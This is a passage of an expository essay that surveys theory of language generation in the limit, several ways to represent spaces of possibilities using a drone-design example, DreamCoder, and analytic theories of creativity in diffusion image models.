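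Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, later removed the condition for the game with an adversary. They showed that validity with full breadth is achievable exactly when the collection meets Angluin's requirement that each candidate L have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of L's members such that no smaller candidate inside L contains them all. A collection fails this requirement if it contains the set of all integers and, for every integer *m*, the set "*m* upwards". Any finite set of integers has a smallest member *m* and so lies inside "*m* upwards", which means the set of all integers has no tell-tale.

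Letting the generator miss a few strings helps only a little. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive integers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. This collection also fails Angluin's requirement, but a generator can exclude the smallest number it has not yet seen and allow everything else. If K leaves out 7, then once 1 to 6 have appeared, the generator excludes only 7 from then on, which is exactly right. If K leaves out nothing, the generator always wrongly excludes one number, which changes as more numbers appear. Kalavasis and colleagues found the precise requirement for missing only finitely many strings, and even the regular languages do not meet it.

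Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently found a collection of regular languages for which the trade-off is unavoidable. Their definition of breadth is easier to satisfy because strings the algorithm produced earlier also count.

These theorems count a generator as a failure if it can produce any invalid string, whether it does so once in a billion attempts or half the time. They therefore do not establish how often a language model must produce falsehoods. A model that gives every string some probability, however small, has full breadth but fails on validity because, as explained in the first section, its support excludes nothing.

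### What a negative example adds

The impossibility results assume that the learner sees only members of K. A learner could also be shown *negative examples*, which are strings marked as not belonging to K. Gold had already shown that if every string eventually appears with a correct label, an algorithm can identify any language on a countable list.

The algorithm uses the obvious strategy that failed before, going down the list and keeping the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate differs from K on at least one string, and the label on that string will rule it out, even if the candidate is too large. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before K, so the algorithm eventually reaches K and stays there. It can then generate all of K and nothing else. For example, if the only candidates are the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings, a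 single label marking *aba* as not in K shows that K is the set of even-length strings.

Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback after their initial training on text, since feedback can mark outputs as wrong. The direction of the argument seems right, but the theorem assumes correct labels that eventually cover every string, while people can label only a few outputs and sometimes label them wrongly. Charikar and Pabbaraju study a related form of feedback, in which the algorithm can submit any string at each step and is told whether it belongs to K.

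A negative example, meaning a case known to be impossible, requires either a test that the case would have passed if it were possible or a well-established law that excludes it. Engineers can sometimes get one by building or simulating a design that fails. Failing to find something is not enough. The failed searches for element 119 do not show that it is impossible, and the naturalist's thousand moths do not show that blue ones are.

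### How much can a valid generator cover?

Full breadth is an extreme demand. A valid generator without it might cover a good part of K or almost none of it. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that outputs only powers of 10 when K is the set of positive integers. Every output is in K, but the generator produces only six numbers from 10 to a million. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can do as badly, because it keeps moving to smaller languages further down the list.

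In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) proposed measuring breadth by *lower density*. They list the members of K in a fixed order, for instance by importance, and measure the fraction of the first *n* that the algorithm outputs before the adversary reveals them. The lower density is the lowest value that this fraction keeps returning close to as *n* grows. If K is the set of all strings of *a* and *b*, ordered by length, the even-length strings have a lower density of one third.

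They found an algorithm that eventually produces only valid strings and always achieves a lower density of at least 1/8. They also explained why no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2. Even if the algorithm knew K from the start, the adversary could always reveal the earliest string in the ordering that neither side had produced, and so produce half of the strings before the algorithm did.

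Later in the year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) closed the gap by proving that 1/2 is achievable for every countable collection. By this measure, then, an algorithm that doesn't know the language can do as well in the long run as one that does.

They also allowed the adversary to withhold some members of K forever. If the strings it reveals have lower density α in K, the algorithm can still guarantee α/2, which is again the best possible. This version is closer to real data, in which many possible cases never appear. Suppose K is the set of all strings and the adversary reveals only those of even length. The loss of odd-length strings described earlier may now be permanent. The even-length strings have lower density 1/3 in K, so the guarantee is 1/6.

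Cai and colleagues reached 1/2 by a simpler route. The original algorithm looks at one more candidate at every step, so it often moves to a language that is too small, and it can lose a string each time an example proves it wrong. Their algorithm looks further down the list only after its current guess has lasted an exponentially long time, and meanwhile it outputs the earliest unclaimed members of that guess. The number of strings lost through wrong guesses then grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The proof has been formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the adversary has to fix its order in advance, the best possible guarantee for an algorithm that makes random choices rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%.

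These figures are consistent with the impossibility of full breadth because they measure something different. Kalavasis and colleagues required a moment after which the generator's range is exactly the rest of K, while density counts everything the algorithm outputs over an endless run. In their first paper on density, Kleinberg and Wei also looked at algorithms that name, at each step, the candidate they are generating from. For some collections, any such algorithm that is eventually valid must keep returning to candidates that cover an arbitrarily small share of K. Its total output can still be broad, even though the candidate it generates from is sometimes very narrow.

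A high density can also hide large gaps, because good coverage in one place makes up for poor coverage in another. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) therefore requires good coverage of every sufficiently large region. A region is a run of consecutive numbers in one dimension and a box in higher dimensions. Such a box could stand for a group of texts that a language model represents as similar.

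By this stricter measure, every valid generator scores zero on some collections, with sparse stretches of unlimited size in its output. A score of 1/2 is again achievable if the candidates are not too deeply nested. The test for this removes every candidate that has a finite set of members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains, then repeats the process on what is left. The collection passes if nothing remains after finitely many rounds. In the integer example, the first round removes every set of the form "*a* upwards", because no smaller candidate contains *a*. The second round removes the set of all integers.

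*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) later gave a formula for the best achievable value for any target in one dimension, and showed that every value from 0 to 1/2 occurs. In one dimension, a single generator can achieve the best value for every target at once, but in two or more dimensions this is not always possible. The paper constructed a collection in which one generator can guarantee 1/4 on a particular language and another can guarantee 1/2 on all the others. For any single generator, the two guarantees add up to at most 1/2, so whoever builds it has to decide which possible targets matter more.

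### What the list of candidates supplies

Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that to explain why generation is tractable "we do not fundamentally require any empirical regularities". This is correct if "regularities" means frequencies and correlations, and it counts against the view that generating new valid cases must depend on statistics. But the algorithm does use regularities in the broader sense of patterns in what the learner has observed, such as every string so far having even length. It uses them when it checks which candidate languages contain all the examples so far.

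The algorithm can exploit that pattern only because the list contains a language of even-length strings. Each candidate is a rule that classifies infinitely many strings as valid or invalid before the first example arrives, so the list is a possibility space that somebody supplied. It is also the learner's hypothesis space, and the guarantee depends on K being in it. Suppose the list contains only the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings, but the true language consists of strings whose length is a multiple of four. The algorithm may then keep producing invalid strings forever, such as those with two, six or ten letters, because no example will ever count against them.

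This is some support for Sloman's view that a learner must grasp what is possible before it can use what it observes. A critic could fairly reply that the list need not contain much knowledge of the subject. It could include every language that a program with a certain amount of memory can recognise, which makes it more like a general notation than a theory of what the world allows. Sloman would probably count a general notation as a way of representing possibilities, but requiring a learner to have one is much weaker than requiring it to have a theory like the bonding rules.

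An algorithm may need many examples when the list of candidates is very general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem puts no limit on how many it needs before its outputs become reliable. Charikar and Pabbaraju found an algorithm for which the number depends only on the list and on K, not on the order in which the adversary reveals the strings. But they also proved that no algorithm can achieve this for every list if it can only check whether particular strings belong to particular candidates.

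The theorem also lets the algorithm choose which new case to produce, so it can stay with safe cases. A planner often cannot choose which case it has to assess. Kleinberg and Mullainathan partly address this by adding prompts, where the adversary supplies the beginning of a string and the algorithm must complete it. Their guarantee covers prompts that have arbitrarily long continuations in every candidate. It does not cover whether *aba* itself belongs to K. If some candidates contain that string and others do not, the learner needs either to see it as an example or to have evidence that rules it out.

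## Ways to represent a space of possibilities

In the language game, the learner received its possibility space as a list of candidate languages. There are several other ways to write down such a space, and a small design problem with invented rules shows how they differ.

A company designing a drone can choose among four power sources (battery, petrol engine, fuel cell or solar panels), five lift mechanisms (fixed wing, single rotor, four rotors, flapping wings or gas balloon) and three body sizes (small, medium or large). That makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. A fuel cell needs the large body, which excludes 10 of them. Flapping wings cannot lift the large body, which excludes another 4 and leaves 46.

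Suppose people have built 12 of the 46. A frequency table assigns zero to both the other 34 and the 14 excluded designs, so it does not distinguish the two groups. Adding one to every count, as in the desert example, does not help, because all 48 then get the same small positive number.

Sloman lists nine ways to criticise a classification. The first two are that it omits some real possibilities and that it includes cases that are not really possible. These are undergeneration and overgeneration again, and checking for them is a good test of any format. A third criticism is that a subdivision may have no theoretical importance. For example, both drone rules treat small and medium bodies alike, so the company could merge the two categories if only these rules mattered.

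### Option tables with constraints

The company already has the simplest format, a table of choices with the options for each, plus rules about which options go together. Computer scientists call this a constraint satisfaction problem. A program solves it by picking an option for one choice, deleting whatever the rules now exclude from the other choices, and then moving to the next choice. If some choice has no options left, the program goes back and changes an earlier pick.

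If the program starts with the fuel cell, the first rule deletes the small and medium bodies. Only the large body remains, so the second rule deletes flapping wings. That leaves four fuel-cell drones, one for each remaining lift mechanism. Each of the other three power sources has 14 designs, so there are 4 + (3 × 14) = 46 designs in total.

In the process, the program has proved that no fuel-cell drone can have flapping wings, which follows only from combining the two rules. It can also use the same table to complete a half-finished design, list the designs nobody has built, or show that no design meets a customer's wishes.

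In *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, Epstein distinguishes *generators*, which produce examples of a concept, from *testers*, which check whether an example belongs to it. The drone table has both, since its options generate combinations and its rules test them. Epstein warns that testers learned from examples are often too broad. For example, a child may call every four-legged animal a dog until someone tells her that one is a horse.

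The table overgenerates where it lacks a rule to exclude a design. For example, it allows a large solar-powered drone with a single rotor, although the panels might never supply enough power. It also undergenerates, because some options are missing. It has no jet engine, and it cannot describe a drone with both a battery and solar panels, because each choice takes exactly one option. Such gaps can be hard to notice when working only within the representation. Epstein's example is LEX, a program from the early 1980s that learned to solve integrals. Its notation could not mark exponents as odd or even, which became apparent only when the program started to need rules that depended on the difference.

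### Grammars and programs

A grammar replaces the fixed list of choices with rules for building things. One rule allows hybrid drones by defining a power supply as either a single source or a single source backed up by another power supply. Because the rule refers to itself, a program can apply it repeatedly, giving 4 supplies with one source, 16 with two, 64 with three, and so on without limit. With up to five sources, there are 1,364 supplies and therefore 20,460 designs, before any rule excludes some of them.

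A grammar can also include the constraints. For the original problem, one rule could let large drones take any power source and any lift except flapping wings, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 designs. Another could let small and medium drones take any lift and any power source except a fuel cell, which gives 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The total is 46, and no design needs checking afterwards. Including the constraints becomes awkward when there are many, because the grammar may need a separate kind of drone for each combination of restrictions.

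Programs are even more flexible. A short program that spaces rotors evenly around a circle can represent drones with three, eight or forty rotors. But in a fully general programming language, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever output a particular design.

Somebody also has to write the grammar or choose the programming language. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that extends its own language as it learns. It starts with some basic operations and a set of tasks, most of which consist of a few examples of inputs and the outputs they should produce. It then repeats three phases:

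1. In the *wake* phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, using its current library of operations.
2. In the *abstraction* phase, it looks for pieces that its solutions share and adds the most useful ones to the library.
3. In the *dreaming* phase, it trains a neural network to predict which operations a task is likely to need.

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the rule for the abstraction phase in a simple form. The best library is the one that minimises

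length of the library + total length of the programs written with it

Suppose three solutions contain the same piece of code, ten symbols long. Writing it out each time takes 30 symbols. Storing it once and referring to it by a one-symbol name takes 10 + 3 = 13 symbols, so it goes into the library. If only one solution used it, storing it would raise the total from 10 to 11, so it would not belong there.

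In one run, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, and used that to find the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls when written with the learned functions, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

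Ellis and colleagues point out that the starting language could already express the sorting program in principle. The library therefore did not enlarge the space of possible programs, but it changed which ones were short enough to find. This falls short of Sloman's hope that machines would extend what they can express. But finding the sorting program without the library would have taken 10⁷² years, so in practice the library did change what the system could propose.

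DreamCoder also learned equations from numerical data. Starting with arithmetic and general operations on lists, it found 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It first built the operations of vector algebra, and then a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both gravity and electrostatic force. People had chosen the laws and supplied suitable data for each, so the system had to find the form of each law but not decide what to investigate.

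*VeriBase* (2026) describes several later systems that follow a similar approach. Stitch finds shared pieces of code more efficiently, and LILO combines Stitch with a language model that helps write the programs. LEGO-Prover and DreamProver build libraries of proved lemmas instead of program parts.

A library that compresses past solutions is useful only if future tasks resemble past ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies the harder case in which a learner must form abstractions one at a time, without knowing which tasks will come next. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) searches directly for a language in which every task in a set has a solution, rather than solving the tasks first and then compressing the solutions. It proves that for certain versions of this problem, an algorithm can always determine whether such a language exists.

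### States and transitions

A design may be possible in general but unreachable from the company's current design. We can represent this by treating each of the 46 designs as a *state*, with a *transition* between two states whenever the workshop can turn one into the other by replacing a single part. Every drone along the way must satisfy both rules.

Suppose the company has a small battery-powered drone with flapping wings and wants a large fuel-cell drone with four rotors. It has to replace three parts, and only one of the six orders works. It must replace the wings first, because the large body cannot have them, then the body, because the fuel cell needs a large one, and finally the battery.

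"Possibly *p*" now means that at least one path from the current state leads to a state where *p* is true. "Necessarily *p*" means that *p* is true in every state on every path. Each can be defined through the other:

necessarily *p* = not possibly (not *p*)

Both come from the logic of branching time, which philosophers have used since Arthur Prior's work in the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*.

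If the workshop can undo every replacement, any of the 46 designs can be turned into any other. But if it can enlarge bodies and not shrink them, a drone with the large body can become only one of the 16 large designs, none of which has flapping wings. "Possibly flapping" is then true of the small drone but false of the large one. An option table cannot represent this difference because it has no current state. Sloman treats questions about what is possible from a given state as a natural extension of the search for possibilities, since people who know that a thing can exist can then find out whether it can exist under particular conditions.

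This format overgenerates if it includes a transition that the workshop cannot make, and undergenerates if it lacks one that the workshop can. A single missing transition may make a large part of the space unreachable. Each added on-off feature doubles the number of states, so a machine with 20 such features has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Planning programs search structures like these for a path to a goal.

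A plain transition system also treats all paths alike, even when some of the steps are doubtful. *Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures* (2025) addresses this by adding degrees of possibility to branching-time logic.

### Degrees of possibility

The economist G. L. S. Shackle began working on graded possibility in the 1940s, using degrees of "potential surprise". Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, proposed a version based on his work on vague concepts, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed the theory further. It gives each case *x* a number π(*x*) between 0, for impossible, and 1, for fully possible. At least one case must get a 1, but any number of them may. For a set of cases A:

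possibility of A = the maximum of π(*x*) over all *x* in A

necessity of A = 1 − possibility of not-A

So a set is as possible as its most possible member, and a claim is certain to the extent that its opposite is impossible.

Suppose the company's engineer is certain of the fuel-cell rule to degree 0.9 and of the flapping-wing rule to degree 0.8. Dubois and Prade's *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* gives a method for turning such statements into scores. A case that breaks a rule gets 1 minus the rule's certainty, and one that breaks no rule gets 1. The 46 allowed designs therefore get 1, the 10 that break the fuel-cell rule get 0.1, and the 4 that break the flapping-wing rule get 0.2.

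The three fuel-cell drones with flapping wings score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The possibility of having such a drone is the highest of these scores, 0.2, so the necessity of having none is 0.8. The conclusion that no fuel-cell drone has flapping wings is therefore as certain as the weaker of the two rules. If the rules' values of 0.9 and 0.8 were probabilities, the conclusion's probability could be as low as 0.7, because the two rules might fail in different cases.

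Possibility scores can describe how easily something could happen or what somebody knows about it. Zadeh uses the first meaning in his example of how many eggs Hans eats for breakfast. Three eggs have a possibility of 1, because Hans could easily eat them, but a probability of only 0.1, because he nearly always eats two. Dubois and Prade more often use the second meaning, where a 1 means only that nothing known rules the case out. This is a much weaker claim than that the case could happen. An engineer who knew nothing about drones would give all 60 combinations a 1, and so overgenerate.

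An earlier survey by the same two researchers, *Possibility Theory and its Applications* (2011), suggests keeping a second score for what people have actually observed. Here a 0 means only that nobody has seen the case yet. If both drone rules are certain, the two scores separate the groups that the frequency table confused:

| Designs | Observed | Not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 already built | 1 | 1 |
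| 34 allowed but untried | 0 | 1 |
| 14 excluded | 0 | 0 |

New evidence changes 0s to 1s in the first column, as when someone builds a new kind of drone, and 1s to 0s in the second, as when someone discovers a new law.

### Ignorance and a known even chance

Supporters of possibility theory often recommend it for representing ignorance. In slides for the UQSay seminar, Dubois compares a die that people have tested many times and found fair with a new one that nobody has thrown. A single probability distribution gives each face a probability of one in six in both cases, so it doesn't show how much more people know about the tested die.

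If nobody has tested a coin, heads and tails both get π = 1. Each then has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 1 − 1 = 0, which means it is entirely possible but not at all certain. Probabilities cannot express this, because they have to add up to one.

But this doesn't yet distinguish the untested coin from a fair one. At least one side must get a 1, so any scores that treat the two sides alike must give both of them a 1. The fair coin ends up with the same scores as the untested one. To separate them, one has to score the coin's *chance* of landing heads instead of the result of the next toss. For a coin known to be fair, a chance of ½ gets 1 and every other chance gets 0. For the untested coin, every chance from 0 to 1 gets 1. Now take the claim that the chance of heads is exactly ½:

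| Coin | Possibility of the claim | Necessity of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Never tested | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Someone who prefers ordinary probability could also put a probability distribution over the coin's chance of heads. If it is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then after ten heads in a row the probability of another is 11/12, by the add-one rule. For the coin known to be fair it is still ½, so ordinary probability can distinguish the coins too. The remaining objection is that an even spread is itself a definite opinion. For example, it implies a probability of exactly 10% that the coin's chance of heads is above 90%, and nothing known about the coin supports this figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* raises the same worry about probability theory in general, which seems to require more definite attitudes than the evidence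 warrants.

Possibility scores can come from data as well as from engineers. *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) surveys ways to derive them from expert estimates, frequencies and a case's distance to known examples. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) uses possibility theory to represent the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions that comes from lack of knowledge. It argues that dividing all the probability among the possible outcomes represents this uncertainty poorly.

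### Sets of probability distributions

Another response to the untested coin is to use many probability distributions at once. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) represents the coin by a set with one distribution for every chance of heads from 0 to 1. The *lower probability* of an event is the lowest value (strictly, the infimum) that the distributions in the set give it, and the *upper probability* is the highest (the supremum). Heads has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 for the untested coin, but both are ½ for the coin known to be fair, so this format distinguishes the two coins even for the next toss.

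Halpern also shows how using a single distribution can lead to unjustified confidence. Someone who gives the untested coin a ½ probability of landing heads, and treats the tosses as independent, must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, despite knowing nothing about the coin.

Suppose the drone company knows only that the next order has at least a 90% chance of being for one of the 12 existing designs and no chance of being for an excluded one. The set then contains every probability distribution consistent with this knowledge. Each untried design has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.1, and each excluded design has 0 for both.

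The same upper probabilities come from a possibility distribution that gives 1 to the built designs, 0.1 to the untried ones and 0 to the rest. Dubois and Prade explain in *Practical Methods* that, in general, one can read a numerical possibility as an upper probability and a necessity as a lower one. In this case, 60 numbers can therefore represent infinitely many probability distributions.

Sets can also hold information that upper and lower probabilities lose. Halpern compares two bags of 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. The first has at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow, and the second has equal numbers of blue and yellow. For both bags, the probability of drawing a blue marble is between 0 and ½. If someone draws a marble and learns that it is not red, the probability that it is blue is exactly ½ for the second bag, but could be anything from 0 to 1 for the first.

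Learning can be difficult with this format. Halpern's rule is to update each distribution separately and discard any that gave the observation a probability of zero. Suppose the untested coin lands heads a million times. One distribution in the set gives heads a probability of 1/100 on each toss. It gave the observed run a tiny but nonzero probability, so it stays in the set and still gives the next head a probability of 1/100. The set also contains distributions with chances of heads arbitrarily close to 0, so the lower probability of heads remains 0 however long the run continues. A practical learner needs another rule for dropping distributions that fit the observations badly, and its designer has to choose the threshold.

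### Energy functions

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, favours *energy functions*, which assign a low number, or energy, to things that are compatible and a high one to things that are not. A simple energy function for the drones assigns 0 to every design that obeys both rules and 10 to every design that breaks either. A program then looks for designs with low energy.

Energies can be converted into probabilities with a standard formula:

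P(*x*) = e^(−E(*x*)) / Z

Here E(*x*) is the energy of design *x*, and Z is the sum of e^(−E) over every design. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is easy to calculate for 60 designs, where it comes to about 46, but adding up 10²⁰ terms one by one is impractical. LeCun suggests skipping this step, since comparing two designs requires only their energies. Skipping it also makes the space easier to extend. If the company adds a jet engine to its options, Z and the probability of every old design change, but the old energies can stay the same.

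LeCun wants machines to learn energy functions from observation. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* explains that in his proposed architecture, JEPA, a network predicts an abstract summary of what will happen rather than every pixel or word. The energy is the error in that prediction, so low energy means the outcome fits the situation.

Training has to do more than lower the energy of the 12 built drones, because a network could do that by giving low energy to all 60 combinations. One remedy is to choose some non-examples and raise their energy. But 34 of the 48 designs that nobody has built are good, so a trainer who chooses from those 48 would probably raise the energy of some good designs. This is the problem of negative examples from the previous section. LeCun prefers methods that limit how much of the space can have low energy. These methods don't require non-examples, but the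 form of the limit and the design of the network then determine which unbuilt drones keep a low energy.

An energy function can be converted into a possibility distribution. If the lowest energy is 0, then e^(−E(*x*)) is 1 for the best case and smaller for the others. This fits how *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) describes the main mathematical difference between the two theories of uncertainty: possibility theory finds a maximum where probability theory adds up or integrates. Both formats have the weakness that someone must choose a threshold, because an energy of 3 or a possibility of 0.05 doesn't by itself show whether a design is impossible or merely odd.

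### How the formats compare

| Format | Overgenerates when | Undergenerates when | Cost of search grows with | What can be learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option table | a rule is missing | an option is missing | number of combinations | rules, from examples and counterexamples |
| Grammar or program | building rules are too loose | no rule builds the case | length of the program | reusable parts, from solved tasks |
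| States and transitions | a transition is unreal | a transition is missing | number of states | transitions, from observed changes |
| Possibility distribution | nobody knows of the obstacle | a supposed law is false | size of the set to maximise over | scores, from experts, similarity or frequencies |
| Set of distributions | some member allows an unreal case | every member gives a real case zero | difficulty of finding the extreme members | bounds, given a rule for dropping bad fits |
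| Energy function | energy is low far from the examples | training raised the energy of good untried cases | difficulty of finding low energies | the whole function, from examples |

The first three formats specify which cases there are, and the last three grade cases already on the list. Scoring the 60 drones more carefully will not add a jet-powered one. This suggests combining the formats, for example by using a grammar to build designs and possibility scores to record how firmly the engineer believes each rule. An energy function over raw images or measurements can score any input, not just those on a list. But almost all of these inputs are noise, so the function's usefulness depends on whether training made noise score badly.

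Keeping a record of what is possible separate from the rest of a program also has practical advantages. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, which reasoned about bacterial infections, consisted of rules for what to do, with no separate description of the organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on logic, later designers kept the two separate, which made the systems easier to modify and better able to explain their conclusions. If a lighter fuel cell came on the market, the drone company would have to change only one rule, whereas with a trained energy function it might have to find new examples and retrain the network.

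### Combinatorial explosion and learned guidance

The usual objection to explicit spaces is that they become too large to search. With ten parts and ten options for each, there are 10¹⁰ designs, and a computer that checks a billion designs a second finishes in ten seconds. With twenty parts, it takes more than 3,000 years. Computer scientists call this growth *combinatorial explosion*. Epstein describes the dilemma it creates for automated discovery, where a very expressive notation opens up an enormous space to search, but one that can express too little restricts what a program can discover.

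Constraints help if they rule out designs early in the search. In the twenty-part problem, a rule that two particular options can't be used together removes 10¹⁸ designs at once. But a limit on total weight may not rule out any designs until the program has chosen most of the parts.

A better reply is that a program does not have to search the space in a fixed order. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of finding a program as roughly

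breadth ^ depth

where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. Suppose a program takes 32 steps with 20 choices at each. That makes about 4 × 10⁴¹ possibilities. If a learned library shortens the program to 5 steps but raises the number of choices to 40, about 100 million remain. If a neural network can then narrow the 40 choices to the 4 most likely, only 4⁵ = 1,024 are left.

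DreamCoder combines a library of program components with a neural network. The library defines the space of possible programs, and the network determines the order in which DreamCoder tries them, starting with those to which it assigns the highest probability. Before any learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. After learning from 128 other tasks, it solved 79.6%. Under the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competitor.

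The explicit space also supplies training data for the network. DreamCoder typically learns from only 100 to 200 tasks, too few to train a large network. So it assembles random programs from its library, uses them to create new tasks, and trains the network on both the new tasks and the real ones. Many of the new tasks combine known parts in ways that the real tasks do not, and a frequency table provides no comparable training data.

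Learned guidance can still keep a program from finding good designs if it gives them too little probability. Suppose the program tries designs from most to least probable, and the network gives one design a probability of *q*. At most 1/*q* designs can be at least as probable, so the program will reach that design within 1/*q* attempts, or 1,000 attempts if *q* is 0.001. But if the network gives a design a probability of zero because it resembles nothing in the training data, the program may never try it.

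The remedy is to use the rules to determine which designs are allowed, and the learned probabilities only to choose which to try first. For example, the program could take 90% of each probability from the network and 10% from a simple formula that gives every allowed design a nonzero probability. The 34 untried drones would then remain in the search, though the program might reach them late. If the formula alone guarantees finding a design within a million attempts, the mixture guarantees finding it within ten million, however low a probability the network gives it. When the network's probabilities are accurate, the search is nearly as fast as with the network alone.

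This arrangement also needs a reliable way to check each proposal. DreamCoder usually has one because it can run a program on the examples and check the output. A drone company would need a good simulation or a test flight, and either could cost far more than generating the design.

Ellis and colleagues tested how much each part of DreamCoder contributes by removing the network from some versions and the growing library from others. The full system solved the most new tasks in every domain. It solved nearly all the tasks in drawing pictures and planning towers of blocks, while no alternative solved more than 60%. These results are good evidence for combining a well-chosen space with learned guidance, but they don't show that a system needs an explicit space, because every version in the comparison had one.

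## How trained networks produce new combinations without a listed space

The systems in the previous section all began with a space that somebody had written down. Neural networks that generate images or text have no such list, but they still produce new combinations. A network's *architecture*, the arrangement of its units and their connections, limits what it can compute. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called *weights*, until the network does well on its examples. The architecture and trained weights together determine which outputs the network can produce, including outputs unlike any training example.

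Anyone who doubts that machines need a separate representation of what is possible can point to trained networks that produce new combinations without a listed space. The inductive bias from a network's architecture and training acts as an implicit possibility space that nobody has to write down or search. The argument is most convincing where researchers can say exactly which new outputs a network will produce and why, as they now can for some image generators.

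### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. Its trainers add random noise to each training image and train the network to recover the original. To make a new image, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from a puzzle about this procedure. The best possible solution to the training task is to calculate the probability that a noisy image started out as each of the training images, then move the noisy image towards the average of the training images, weighted by those probabilities.

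Suppose there are only two training images, each a single pixel, with values −1 (black) and +1 (white). If the noise has a variance of 0.5 and the current value is 0.2, the probability that the pixel started out white is 69%. The weighted average is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, so the value moves up. In a simple version of the process, the value is 0.32 when the variance has halved, and the probability of white is then 93%. Each move toward white makes white more probable, and the pixel ends up white.

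The same happens with whole images. A model that solved its training task perfectly would turn any noise into an exact copy of a training image, so a model that produces original images must have solved it imperfectly.

### Mosaics of training patches

Convolutional networks, a common type of image network, fail at it in a particular way. They apply the same small filters all over the image. This makes them *local*, since each pixel's new value depends only on a neighbourhood around it. It also gives them *translation symmetry*, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best solution to the training task under each of these constraints:

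| Constraint | What the model can generate |
|---|---|
| none | exact copies of training images |
| translation symmetry | training images shifted to one side or up or down |
| locality | mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| both | mosaics of training patches in any position |

Under locality, the model calculates where the noisy image came from separately for each neighbourhood, so distant parts of the image can end up matching different training images. Each pixel in the finished mosaic has the value at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its neighbourhood.

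Their simplest example has one all-black training image, one all-white one, and neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels. Each pixel in a finished image then only has to be black or white and match the majority of the 3 × 3 square centred on it. Vertical stripes meet this condition if each is at least two pixels wide, counting the left and right edges as joined. On an image 32 pixels wide, 4,870,846 patterns that vary only from left to right meet it, including the two training images.

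To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same noise to their equations and to trained networks, then compared the finished images. The equations require no training, but they use the training images and one quantity calibrated to the networks, the size of the neighbourhood, which shrinks as the image takes shape. The test covered four collections of small pictures: digits, clothing, faces, and a mixture of animals and vehicles. The median *r*² between prediction and output, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the collection and the network. Kamb told Quanta Magazine that creativity followed automatically from imposing locality.

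The theory also predicts the networks' mistakes. The networks trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and so did the equations. In the late stages, a neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can become a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

The two kinds of network in the test also show the difference between a hypothesis space and an inductive bias. The ResNet could use at most 17 × 17 pixels of a 32 × 32 image at each step, so the copying solution was outside its hypothesis space. The U-Net could use the whole image, but on most of the collections it behaved as if it could not. The exception was faces, where eyes and mouths appear in similar places in most portraits, and the U-Net's outputs fitted the version of the theory in which patches keep their positions.

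### Larger image models

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, present evidence that locality comes from statistical properties of the images, so architecture may not be its only source. These properties could explain why a U-Net would act locally when its architecture doesn't force it to. If so, a regularity in the data also helps set the limits of what the network can invent.

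More powerful image models usually include *attention* layers, which let each part of an image draw on any other part. Kamb and Ganguli tested their local theory, unchanged, on a U-Net with attention. The median *r*² fell to 0.77 on 100 images, still well above the 0.48 for a theory in which the model only copies. In many cases the network seemed to form a recognisable object out of the mosaic the theory predicted. *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to attention and predicts that attention makes the image as a whole more consistent.

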